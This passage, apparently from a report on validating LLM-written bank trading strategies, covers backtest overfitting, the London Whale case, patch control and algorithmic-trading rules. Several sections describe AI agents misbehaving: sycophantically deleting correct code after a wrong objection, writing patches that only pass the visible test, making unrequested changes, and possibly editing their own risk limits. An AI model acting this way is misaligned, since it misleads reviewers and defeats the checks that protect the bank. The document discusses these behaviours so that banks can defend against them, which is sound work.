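If the agent's 1,000 variants were independent, its 1.4 would be no better than luck, because the best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies would reach at least 1.4 about 58% of the time.

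Shorter tests make this worse because s is larger when there is less data. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested its strategies on only 139 days of data after a search of 545 trials. In that search, luck alone would be expected to produce a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized.

### Correlated variants and the deflated Sharpe ratio

However, the agent's variants are correlated. One with a five-day look-back and one with a six-day look-back hold mostly the same stocks, so their returns tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of variants has the same correlation ρ, the expected best ratio is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. The effective N is the number of independent strategies that would give the same expected best ratio. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected best ratio is 1.03 and the effective N is about 50. At 0.8, they are 0.65 and about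 eight.

A lucky period can also improve the results of all the correlated variants at once. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 worthless variants would still reach 1.4 about 13% of the time, and at a correlation of 0.8, about 3% of the time.

In practice, the correlations differ from pair to pair. A common solution is to group variants that behave alike and count the groups, as *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) did. The validator should do this from the return series of all 1,000 variants rather than accept the desk's estimate, because a lower effective N makes the strategy look better.

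The deflated Sharpe ratio, also by Bailey and López de Prado, turns the comparison with luck into a confidence level. In the formula, SR is the strategy's measured ratio, SR₀ is the expected best from luck, both per day, and T is the number of days:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below the value in brackets. Skewness and kurtosis measure the shape of the returns, and a strategy with rare large losses gets a lower score. The usual pass mark is 0.95. With normally distributed returns, the agent's ratio of 1.4 over five years gives these results:

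| Effective N | Expected best from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.45 |

The strategy would pass only if its 1,000 variants amounted to about eight independent ones. In the first row, a developer chose one strategy in advance and tested only that, so there is almost nothing to correct. This gives developers a practical reason to write down the hypothesis and its details before the agent starts searching.

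Gencay applied the method to an agent that built strategies from a fixed menu of parts, using GPT-4.1 and prices of large US stocks from 2017 to 2021. The system recorded 102 trials, and the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. Luck accounted for 1.21 of that, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the agent had never seen, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It returned 4.7% over the four years, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%. A similar search with Claude Sonnet 5 found a strategy whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

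Gencay also tested a plain short-term reversal strategy on the same stocks. After trading costs, its Sharpe ratio was −0.04 in the first period and −0.20 in the second. The bank's strategy may differ in its details, but the validator should ask which of them could raise the ratio from near zero to 1.4.

The deflated ratio can also reject strategies that go on to make money. In five shorter searches, Gencay's agent settled on the same family of strategies each time. All five chosen strategies failed the test but were profitable in the later period, with ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Holding the stocks had a ratio of 0.60 in those years, so the profits may have come from a rising market. A strategy that fails the test may still have value, but the evidence is too weak to rule out luck.

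### How backtests compare with later results

Evidence from strategies written by people suggests that a validator should expect performance to fall sharply after the backtest. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 strategies that users had built on Quantopian, an online platform for writing and testing trading programs. Each strategy had at least six months of later data that its author could not have used. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, and the gap between the backtest and later results was larger for strategies that users had backtested more often. Volatility and the largest past loss were better predictors than the Sharpe ratio, so a backtest may be more useful for setting a loss limit than for forecasting a profit.

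Six months is a short test, so noise in the later results explains some of the weak relationship. But strategies in live trading have also done much worse than their backtests. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reviews a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading. The same fall would reduce the agent's Sharpe ratio from 1.4 to about 0.4. The decline was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Some of the decline may come from changing markets and competitors copying what works, rather than from selecting lucky backtests.

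There is much less evidence on whether strategies written by LLMs stay profitable. The best-known benchmarks, including *BacktestBench* and work by Khoroshilov and colleagues, test whether an LLM can turn a description into a working backtest, so even a perfect score would not show that any strategy makes money.

Li and colleagues report the most favourable result. Their system used GPT-4o to write and improve strategy code, and they tested it on six assets from July 2024 to June 2025, after the LLM's cutoff. Its Sharpe ratios ranged from 1.22 to 2.31, and it beat the rival agents and buying and holding on every asset. But the test lasted only a year, and over a year luck alone moves a Sharpe ratio by about 1 in either direction. The assets also included Nvidia, Tesla and bitcoin, which all rose strongly.

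Published tests are often no stronger than that. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on LLM trading, 75 of which included a trading test. The median test lasted 12 months, and 51% of the tests deducted no trading costs. Only 9% of the papers corrected their results for the number of trials. Another 31% reported a count, but more than half of those counts were of repeated runs of the same set-up, not of the strategies tried. Zhang sells research tools in this area and used LLMs to code the papers, though a program checked every supporting quotation against the text.

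Trading costs matter a lot to a reversal strategy because it trades so often. Suppose it replaces 80% of its $10 million of positions each week. Selling the old positions and buying new ones means trading $16 million a week, or $832 million a year. At 0.05% per trade, the rate Wang used, this costs about $416,000 a year, or 4.2% of the portfolio. If the agent's backtest ignored these costs, including them lowers the return from 14% to 9.8% and the Sharpe ratio from 1.4 to just under 1. At about 0.17% per trade, the profit disappears. Zhang recommends that every trading paper report this break-even cost, the number of strategies searched, and the LLM's training cutoff. A validator can ask the desk for the same figures.

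### What the validator can test, and for how long

The validator should first obtain the full trial log, with the daily returns of all 1,000 variants, and compare it with the software's record of program runs. A session missing from the log would make the effective N too low. If the code had look-ahead, the developer has to fix it and rerun all the variants, because a different one may now rank first. The agent's rule for choosing a winner also matters. If the 20 best variants have similar look-backs and ratios, the result is more believable than if one variant's ratio is far above those of its neighbours.

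The validator can use the log to estimate how good a backtest the search could have produced by luck, but only a test on new data can show whether the strategy works. In the worked example, the agent had access to all five years, so none of the original data are new. For its next strategy, the desk could keep the final year of prices outside the agent's sandbox. The validator can use that year only once, because if the strategy fails and the developer sends it back to the agent, testing the revised version would be another trial on the same data.

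The validator has to test the present strategy on prices from after delivery, because only these could not have influenced either the agent's search or the LLM's training. Data from before the five-year period played no part in the search, but the LLM has probably read about them. The last months of the backtest may fall after the LLM's training cutoff, but the agent used them in its search. In the table, the margin is 2 divided by the square root of the number of years, which is two standard deviations of the measured Sharpe ratio. The table assumes that the LLM's training text ended eight months before the backtest did.

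| Data | Did the agent search them? | Could the LLM have read about them? | Length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's backtest | Yes | Mostly | 5 years | ±0.9 |
| Earlier years | No | Yes | 10 years | ±0.6 |
| Backtest months after the cutoff | Yes | No | 8 months | ±2.4 |
| Paper trading after delivery | No | No | 3 months | ±4 |

Data from after the model's training cutoff are the cleanest, but they cover the shortest period. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls this a trap, since long backtests of LLM traders are misleading and the period after the cutoff is too short for reliable conclusions. Fixed code is less exposed to the model's memory than an LLM trader is, so the years before the cutoff are probably the most useful test for the reversal strategy. The validator should rebuild the list of the 200 largest stocks as it stood at each date, so that companies that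 later failed are included.

Jia found that LLMs' effective knowledge cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the dates their vendors gave. The vendor's date is therefore the safer choice, although it shortens the clean period further. If several LLMs worked on the strategy, including any that patched it, the latest of their cutoff dates applies.

In paper trading, the program receives live prices and records the orders it would have sent. Three months of paper trading provide very little evidence about profit. A worthless strategy has about a 24% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1.4 over three months, and a strategy whose true ratio is 1.4 has the same chance of earning less than the risk-free rate. A true ratio of 1.4 takes about two years to stand two standard deviations above zero. Gencay puts the time at about eleven years for a true ratio of 0.6.

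Paper trading is much better at finding look-ahead. After three months, the validator runs the backtest over the same 60 or so trading days and compares its positions with those the program recorded live. With 200 stocks, that gives about 12,000 comparisons. If the backtest holds a stock that the live program did not, it may have used a price that arrived late or that the data vendor later corrected. The validator can also compare the backtest's price with the market price when the live program was ready to trade, which would expose the Monday-close error on the first day. But paper orders don't move the market, so the validator still won't know how much worse the prices would be if the bank traded real money.

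## Challenging the strategy and deciding whether to approve it

The validator of the reversal strategy now has a list of findings. The program drops stocks with missing prices, the backtest trades at a closing price the bank could not have obtained, and luck in the search may explain much of the Sharpe ratio. Even a complete list does not protect the bank if the desk explains the findings away or a committee approves the strategy and nobody fixes the problems.

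### One finding from discovery to approval

The missing-price fault hides the bank's losses on halted stocks. The validator records it, grades it as serious and attaches as evidence the run on made-up prices in which the program reported no loss. The accountable developer then agrees with the finding or disputes it with their own evidence. If they agree, the desk repairs the code or asks the bank to accept the fault. The validator tests any repair, the owner updates the inventory, and someone decides whether the strategy may trade.

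Effective challenge requires incentive, competence and influence, and a different person needs them at each step.

| Step | Who acts | Incentive | Competence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | Validator | Their pay does not depend on approval. | They know the market well enough to think of trading halts. | The desk cannot choose another validator. |
| Answer | Accountable developer | Admitting a fault costs them less than hiding it. | They can explain the code themselves. | They can delay the launch to investigate. |
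| Fix or accept | Developer fixes; a risk executive outside the desk accepts | The executive answers for later losses and earns nothing from the launch. | They can estimate the loss if the fault remains. | They can refuse the desk's request. |
| Record | Model owner, with the validator checking | Internal audit looks for stale entries. | They can tell a repair from a promise. | The validator can reopen the finding. |
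| Approve | Committee or named individual | The bank judges them on losses as well as launches. | They can question the validation report. | They can keep the program off the exchange. |

The PRA separates validation from approval, so validators make recommendations and an approval authority decides. The approval authority should also make sure that the desk makes the repairs the validators recommended. Validators should be able to take concerns to the board or its committees, which matters most when the head of a profitable desk outranks them.

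### JPMorgan's new risk model in 2012

In 2012, a badly flawed model passed through JPMorgan Chase's review group and approval process. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. One of the office's traders took positions so big that rivals called him the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

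The bank limited the portfolio partly through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the most the portfolio should lose on 19 days out of 20. A lower estimate lets traders hold larger positions under the same limit. In January 2012 the portfolio helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million while the investment office waited for a new model that would give a lower estimate.

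A mathematician in London built that model. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that he had never developed a VaR model before and did not get the support he asked for. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next by hand.

The bank's Model Review Group noticed that the process was manual and that the model gave some rarely traded contracts the same price day after day, which made them look less volatile than they were. The group approved the model anyway but said the investment office should automate the process and correct the pricing (Kwak, 2013, *The Importance of Excel*). The task force found that the group had required only limited back-testing and had not compared the new model's results with the old one's. The reviewers had reasoned that a more sophisticated model would naturally be more accurate.

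The reviewers were also under pressure. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force on an email of 23 January, in which the trader who managed the modeler told him to keep the pressure on the bank's model validators and quantitative researchers. The task force saw some evidence that the review group had hurried as a result, and thought the group might have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

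The new model went live at the end of January and cut the investment office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. By the end of March the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in net notional value, the face value of its contracts after offsetting opposite positions.

Only after the losses did the review group find that nobody had automated the model, and that one formula was wrong. To measure how much a rate had moved, the modeler meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates:

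intended: (new − old) / [(new + old)/2]

spreadsheet: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula gives 9.5% and the spreadsheet gives 4.8%. The spreadsheet's answer is always half the intended one, so the task force concluded that the error had probably halved the estimated volatility and lowered the VaR. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The formula error may not account for the whole difference, because the two models used different methods and the new one had other errors.

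Anyone who recalculated a single day by hand could have found the mistake, but nobody on the desk had a reason to look. Kwak argues that if the error had doubled the VaR instead, the traders would have had less room to trade and the bank's experts would have examined the model in detail. Errors that let traders take more risk are therefore more likely to go uncorrected.

The reviewers had the competence to see several of the problems but lacked the influence to enforce their conditions. The model stayed in use even though the investment office had not met them. Even a correct VaR might not have stopped the trades. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April, and the trading continued despite them.

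According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the board's review committee later recommended that the bank set out the "capabilities, stature, and independence" it expected of its risk staff. These qualities correspond closely to competence, influence and incentive. The review committee also wanted the board's risk committee to receive more systematic reports on model approvals.

### What a coding agent would have changed

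A coding agent could have replaced the copying and pasting with a program in an afternoon and given the modeler some of the support he lacked. But the clumsy spreadsheets were also the most visible sign that something was wrong. An agent can put the same wrong denominator into tidy code with tests and a fluent document, which gives reviewers less reason to be suspicious.

Errors would be even more likely to make results look better than they are. At JPMorgan, a mistake of this kind survived because nobody questioned it. An agent that tries 1,000 variants and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio selects for such mistakes, since a variant that omits losses on halted stocks will tend to rank above one that counts them. The developer's inexperience would also matter more because, unlike the modeler in London, a developer who only typed a request may not have had a formula in mind.

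If traders pressure validators, nobody enforces deadlines for meeting approval conditions, or managers tolerate hundreds of limit breaches, a bank will have those problems whether a person or an LLM writes its code.

### When the developer passes the question to the agent

If a validator asks why the program ignores missing prices, a developer who wrote that line might remember the reason. If the coding agent wrote it, the developer can forward the agent's explanation, but the agent generates that explanation when the developer asks, so it isn't a record of why the line was written and may be different the next day. The bank should therefore require each answer to state whether it is based on the developer's own knowledge, the session log, a test, or the agent's explanation, and should accept only a test or the log as settling a factual question.

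An agent's agreement can mislead a validator as much as a bad explanation can. If the validator wrongly believes that the data feed already adjusts prices for share splits, and objects that the program adjusts them again, a human author would probably show that the feed doesn't adjust them. The agent may instead apologize and delete the program's adjustment. After the next two-for-one split, the stock would appear to have fallen by 50%, and a reversal strategy would buy a large amount of it.

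Researchers call this tendency to give way sycophancy. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three LLMs questions on mathematics and medicine and then contradicted their answers. The LLMs changed their answers in 58% of cases, usually for the better, but in about 15% of all cases they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev asked LLMs to prove false theorems. GPT-5, the best of those tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

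Those LLMs are now old, but Young's 2026 experiment with misleading hints gives a similar figure. The LLMs switched to the wrong answer about 29% of the time, assuming each LLM saw every question with every hint, though only some of the hints were someone's opinion. None of these experiments involved an agent that could run the code to check an objection. An agent that does so should give in less often, so the developer should ask it to test each objection before changing the code.

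Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that LLMs were more likely to accept a user's wrong counterargument when it came as a follow-up than when they saw both positions side by side. A developer can therefore open a fresh session and ask which of two readings of the split adjustment is correct, without revealing who holds which. The validator can also include one objection they know to be false, if the bank's policy allows it. If the desk accepts that objection and changes the code, its other answers deserve less trust.

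### Repairs that only fit the test

The validator demonstrated the missing-price fault with a test in which a stock stops trading for, say, three days and reopens 40% lower. If the desk tells the agent to make this test pass, the agent could write a patch that keeps a halted stock at its last price for three days. The patched code would pass the test, but it would still drop a stock on the fourth day of a month-long halt and omit the loss.

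Once the agent has seen the test, a pass is weak evidence that the fault is fixed. The validator should give the desk a few example cases and withhold others. It should also give the desk the rule that every holding must stay in the accounts until the bank sells it or its value is zero. A patch that fails on one case in five has only about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of passing 15 withheld cases drawn from many kinds of halt. When a withheld case fails, the validator can tell the desk which rule the program broke without sharing the data. The desk will still learn a good deal about the withheld cases over several rounds, so the validator will then need new ones.

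The bank should also close a finding only when its cause is fixed, not just its symptom. Here the symptom is a missing loss, and the cause is a line that deletes any stock with incomplete data. That line may also remove a stock whose volume figure arrived late, or a company that listed last month. Before the validator closes the finding, the developer should name the cause, list everything else it affects and show that the repair covers the whole list. The agent may have made the same error in other strategies, and each of those needs its own finding.

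An oral defence shows whether the developer could have written such a list. The developer answers questions for an hour, using the specification and their own notes but no AI system. The best questions have answers that the validator can check by running the program. For example, the validator might ask what happens to the positions if all 200 stocks fall by 5% (nothing, because the signal subtracts the average), or what the program does with a short sale when the exchange halts the stock. "I don't know" is acceptable if the developer can say how to find out, but a developer who says it to most of the questions cannot yet take responsibility for the code.

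The method favours people who talk well, and it can miss accidental errors. The modeler at JPMorgan might have explained his intended formula perfectly, because his mistake was entering a different one in the spreadsheet.

### How much code a validator can read

A validator who reads 100 lines an hour, slowly enough to trace each quantity through the program, needs six hours, or about a full working day, to read 600 lines. Recalculating sample days and running property tests bring the total to about three days. If testing the backtest, holding the oral defence and rechecking repairs take three more, one strategy needs about six days of a validator's time.

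Forty such strategies contain 24,000 lines of code and would take one validator 240 days to validate, more than a working year of about 220 days. If a desk submits two strategies a week, the bank needs 2.4 full-time validators for that desk alone.

Agents write code far faster than a validator can read it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. At that rate, nearly 49,000 lines a day, all forty strategies could be written in a morning. A validator reading 600 lines a day would need about four years to read a program the size of Bun. However, Sumner could compare the new program with the existing one, and a new trading strategy has no such counterpart. The speed of the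 rewrite is therefore little guide to how quickly anyone could establish that a new strategy is right.

Banks usually handle a shortage of validators by tiering models by risk. If 4 of the 40 strategies get the full six days, 12 get three days and the remaining 24 get half a day each, the total falls from 240 days to 72. SR 26-2 supports tiering, since it lets banks do much less for immaterial models.

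The 24 strategies in the lowest tier could together hold $240 million, and one agent may have put the same fault into many of them. A half-day review of each may not reveal it. The bank can add a full review of five low-tier strategies picked at random, which takes about 28 more days. If eight of the 24 share a fault that a full review would reveal, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. For a fault in a single strategy, the chance is only 21%, but that fault puts no more than $10 million at risk. Tiering combined with random checks therefore solves most of the capacity problem.

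The bank can also reduce the amount of new code. If 400 of each program's 600 lines load data and place orders, the desks could share one approved version of those lines. The validators would then read 8,400 lines instead of 24,000. A fault in the shared lines would affect every strategy, so they deserve the most thorough review.

### Who answers for the decision

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes a named executive personally accountable for how the bank reviews and approves trading code. Regulators approve the people who hold a bank's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalize that manager if it shows that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken.

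The PRA expects the senior manager for model risk to be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the firm's models. Their duties may include ensuring effective challenge, reviewing validation reports, acting promptly on problems and providing enough resources. A growing queue of unreviewed strategies or a validator with no time to read the code is therefore this person's concern. Owners, developers and users remain responsible for their own parts, so the desk is responsible too. Approving the deployment of a trading algorithm is also a certification function under the FCA's rules, so the bank must confirm every year that whoever does it is fit for the job.

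A case about outsourcing suggests how a regulator might treat reliance on a coding agent. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. He had not ensured that TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A senior manager who relied on an agent's report that all tests pass would have an even weaker defence, because the agent has no responsibility for what it reports.

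The United States has no equivalent regime. JPMorgan's board assigned responsibility after the event by cutting Dimon's pay from $23 million for 2011 to $11.5 million for 2012, as JPMorgan Chase reported. The bank also replaced the investment office's senior managers and took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved.

### Approve, approve with limits or refuse

The approver can let the strategy trade as proposed, let it trade under restrictions, or refuse. When validation reveals significant deficiencies, the PRA expects firms to consider restrictions, including a ban on particular uses. Trading before approval counts as an exception, which should be temporary and have senior management's support.

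A limit is a good response to uncertainty, because it caps what the bank can lose while it learns more. It is a poor response to a known error, which the desk can simply fix. For the reversal strategy, the findings so far look like this:

| Finding | Position now | Would a smaller limit deal with it? |
|---|---|---|
| The volatility cap affected no trades | Repaired; the validator still has to check turbulent days | Not needed once the check succeeds |
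| Halted stocks disappear | Open | No, because the losses that should set the limit are missing |
| The backtest trades at a price already past | Open; a day's delay cuts the Sharpe ratio from 1.4 to 0.5 | No |
| The backtest may leave out trading costs | Open; they would take about 4.2% a year | No |
| The agent chose the best of 1,000 variants | Only new data can settle how much was luck | Yes, in part |
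| Nobody has tested the liquidity explanation | Open | Yes, in part |
| The developer has not shown that they understand the code | Open | No |

With annual volatility of 10%, a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 means a return of 5% above the risk-free rate. If the backtest left out trading costs, subtracting those costs of 4.2% leaves an excess return of about 0.8%, or roughly $80,000 a year on $10 million, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.08. These figures don't account for luck in the search or losses on halted stocks.

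The approver should refuse this version. The desk may continue to run it on paper, since no money is at risk, and can resubmit it after correcting the trade prices, costs and missing data and rerunning all 1,000 variants. The developer would also have to pass an oral defence and test the liquidity explanation on earlier decades.

If the corrected strategy then showed a Sharpe ratio of 0.9 after costs, and the only open question was whether that result was luck, it would be reasonable to approve the strategy with a limit of perhaps $1 million. The approval should expire on a set date, after which the bank's systems reject the program's orders unless the validator has confirmed that the desk met every condition. JPMorgan's reviewers also attached conditions to their approval, but it stayed in force even though nobody met them.

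## Controlling patches and limiting live trading

Suppose the approver lets the corrected reversal strategy, with its Sharpe ratio of 0.9 after costs, trade with $1 million. The approval covers only the version of the program whose hash is in the model inventory. Within a month the desk will probably want to change the program, perhaps because the data vendor has renamed a field or a trader wants orders to go out ten minutes earlier. The agent can write either patch in minutes. The bank has to decide how much of the earlier checking to repeat, and it needs controls that cap the loss when a faulty patch gets through.

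### Which changes count as material

Under SS1/23, the PRA expects a firm's policies to set out what makes a model change material, who approves such a change, and what validation and monitoring must follow. Developers should run the versions of the model from before and after a material change and compare both sets of outputs with actual outcomes. The depth of the independent review should match the materiality of the change.

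SR 26-2 does not define a material change. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write only that the timing and nature of validation depend on factors including how often and how much a model changes. They also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring until then. A US bank could treat an emergency patch this way.

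The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives a more practical definition. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must timestamp, approve and record every such change. The briefing, published in February, is non-binding (ESMA, 2026).

A patch's line count is not part of this definition and is a poor guide to the patch's effect. The reversal program calculates its signal with the line `signal = -(ret5 - average)`. If a patch deletes the minus sign, the program buys last week's winners and sells the losers. In the earlier three-stock example, it would buy $5 million of the stock that rose 6% and sell short $5 million of the one that fell 4%. Position sizes and the balance between purchases and short sales stay the same, so a limit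 on either would not block the trades. By contrast, a 200-line patch that rewrites the file-reading code may leave every order unchanged.

| Patch | Size | Effect on orders | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the minus sign in the signal | 1 character | Every position reverses | Material: it changes the decision rule |
| Raise the volatility cap from 12% to 15% | 1 character | Larger positions on turbulent days only | Material: it changes a risk control |
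| Add 50 stocks to the list | 1 line | New positions, and smaller old ones | Material: it widens the scope |
| Switch to another price vendor | 1 line | Perhaps none on past data | Material: the new feed may behave differently in live trading |
| Rewrite the file reader | 200 lines | None | Minor, once a comparison has confirmed this |

A developer who wants a patch to go live has a reason to call it minor, so the validator should classify it after seeing how it changes the orders. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some of the ten principal trading firms it examined (firms that trade with their own money) required a senior manager to approve every change. Some also looked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. A bank could check for such errors by having the validator re-examine one in ten minor patches, chosen at random.

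ESMA also warns that small changes can accumulate into a material one that nobody has tested. A bank can measure this by comparing the two versions' positions in each stock:

difference = (sum of |new − old|) / (sum of |old|)

Identical positions give 0%, and reversing every position gives 200%. If ten patches each cause a 3% difference in the same direction, the program ends up differing by 30% from the one the validator approved. The bank should therefore compare each new version with both the one it replaces and the last fully validated one. It could require a new validation once the difference passes 10% on any day in the test data. The PRA's expectation also covers material changes that build up over time in models that recalibrate themselves, so a strategy that an agent rewrites every night would need this comparison too.

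### A patch from request to release

Suppose a large company has just joined the stock market, and the developer wants the program to ignore any new company until it has 60 days of prices. Before asking the agent for the patch, the developer writes down the reason and predicts which orders will change. The five-year test data contain two new companies, whose first 60 days don't overlap, so orders should differ on 120 days. On those days every position may shift a little, because removing one stock changes the average. On the other 1,140 days, all 200 positions should be the same as before the patch.

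The validator then runs the old and new versions on the same data, starting each day from the same holdings. The data should include the made-up trading halts and turbulent prices from the original validation. Suppose the orders differ on the 120 expected days and on 17 others. The developer traces the 17 to a rounding function that the agent rewrote without being asked. The new function may be better, but it is a second change, so the developer should restore the original or submit the rewrite separately. The patch can move on only when someone has explained every difference.

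The validator also reruns the tests that check the final orders against the position and volatility limits, even if the patch doesn't mention those limits. In the first version of this program, the volatility cap failed between the calculation and the order, and any patch to the code between those steps could break it again.

A new version should be released in stages. It might trade on paper beside the old one for a week, then with $100,000 for a week, and then with the full $1 million. The first two weeks show whether the program sends the orders that the comparison predicted when it runs on live data. The trading servers should start only programs whose hashes are on the approved list, so that an old copy somebody forgot to replace cannot trade.

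The bank also needs a tested way to return to the old version. It should keep the old program with its settings and data formats, and practise switching back in paper trading while the new version holds positions. Otherwise the bank may learn during an emergency that the old program can't read the new position file, or ignores holdings in stocks it doesn't recognize.

### When the vendor replaces the LLM

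A vendor's update to the LLM gives the bank no reason to revalidate the approved program, but the updated LLM will write the next patch. What the bank knew about the old LLM, such as how often its patches contained faults and which faults the validator's own LLM tended to miss, may not apply to the new one.

A new LLM may also undo deliberate choices in the code if it isn't given the reasons for them. For example, a line that keeps a halted stock in the accounts at its last price can look like a mistake, and an LLM more prone to cleaning up code might delete it while fixing something else. Comments in the code help, but a test that fails when the line is deleted protects it better.

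Before letting a new LLM patch approved strategies, the bank can test it on 20 past patch requests, giving it the code as it stood before each patch. The bank then compares the orders generated by the LLM's versions with those generated by the versions it accepted at the time. If all 20 match, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate of faulty patches is below about 14%, provided the old requests resemble future ones. If it tests 60 requests and all match, the limit falls to about 5%. Neither result is strong enough to justify skipping any checks, but the test would expose an LLM that is much worse than its predecessor. The bank could also treat the new LLM's first ten patches as material changes, regardless of what they alter.

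The bank needs a contract or a setting that fixes the LLM's version so that it knows when the LLM writing its code has changed, because a vendor may keep the same product name for a new version. In case the LLM is withdrawn, the bank could keep a second vendor's LLM tested and ready, or make sure that the accountable developer can repair the program by hand. The FCA has identified a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

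If the strategy calls an LLM while it trades, a vendor update changes the trading itself. The bank would then have to stop the strategy until it had tested the new version.

### How faults from frequent patches add up

Suppose the agent writes 100 patches a year for the strategy, 5% of them contain a fault that changes trades, and the bank's checks catch 80% of the faults. These rates are illustrative. Each patch then has a 5% × 20% = 1% chance of bringing a fault into live trading. Over the year the bank should expect one such fault, and the chance of at least one is:

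1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% would reduce this to 22%. Cutting the number of patches from 100 to 25 would have the same effect and is probably easier, but the desk would have to ask for fewer changes. Combining the same changes into fewer, larger patches would not help, because the faults would still be there and the comparison would be harder to explain.

Across 40 strategies, the original rates would bring 40 faults a year into live trading. The average number active at any time is the yearly number multiplied by how long each fault lasts, in years. If the bank takes six months to notice a fault, about 20 are active on an average day, compared with fewer than one if it takes a week. Faster monitoring therefore greatly reduces the number of active faults, even when the checks before release stay the same.

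The checks may also get worse as the volume rises. If reviewing a patch takes two hours, 4,000 patches need about four and a half full-time validators, and a bank with only two will be tempted to hurry. Similarly, AI is finding security flaws faster, and Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA has asked firms to consider where repairing them is likely to cause bottlenecks in validation, patch testing and the introduction of changes.

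### Rules on algorithmic trading

Rules on algorithmic trading apply whether an employee, a vendor or an LLM wrote the program. Many of them are binding, unlike most model-risk guidance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange. A bank usually reaches the market through such a firm, often one in its own group.

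Under the rule, the broker must have automatic controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. It must keep a written description of the controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. In 2015, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, issued Regulatory Notice 15-09, which recommends practices for assessing risk, developing and testing code, running trading systems and involving compliance staff.

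The EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading are in a 2017 regulation, RTS 6, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. ESMA points out that the EU's rules also apply to banks when their investment services involve algorithmic trading. The rules still cover a program that chooses the quantity or timing of orders, even if a trader approves each one.

In Britain, SS5/18 (2018) sets out the PRA's expectations for algorithmic trading at the banks and investment firms it supervises. Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo* describes RTS 6 as the minimum and SS5/18 as adding prudential and operational expectations. A London desk trading the reversal strategy could therefore have to meet SS1/23, SS5/18 and RTS 6.

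RTS 6 is the most specific about testing. The law firm Macfarlanes lists conformance tests, stress tests, and a yearly self-assessment and validation. A conformance test checks that the program communicates correctly with the exchange's system. ESMA expects a firm's stress test to show that its systems can handle twice its highest trading volume of the previous six months. Firms must test an algorithm before deployment and again after a material change. RTS 6 also calls for cautious deployment with preset limits, including on the number of instruments and the size of orders.

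The pre-trade limits in RTS 6 include price collars, which reject orders too far from the market price, and caps on order value, order volume and the number of messages. The regulation also requires a kill function, which lets the firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once in an emergency. ESMA adds that a firm using outside suppliers must be able to suspend its algorithms without their consent.

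*AI in Trading* (2026), published by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, explains that limits on live trading sit outside any AI component and check its output before it reaches the market. The practitioners the board consulted knew of no generative AI in direct trading, and they thought existing controls managed many of the risks well. That assessment would change if firms put AI inside the control layer. A coding agent that can edit the limits has in effect entered that layer, even if no LLM runs during trading. The bank should therefore keep the limits in a separate program that the agent cannot change.

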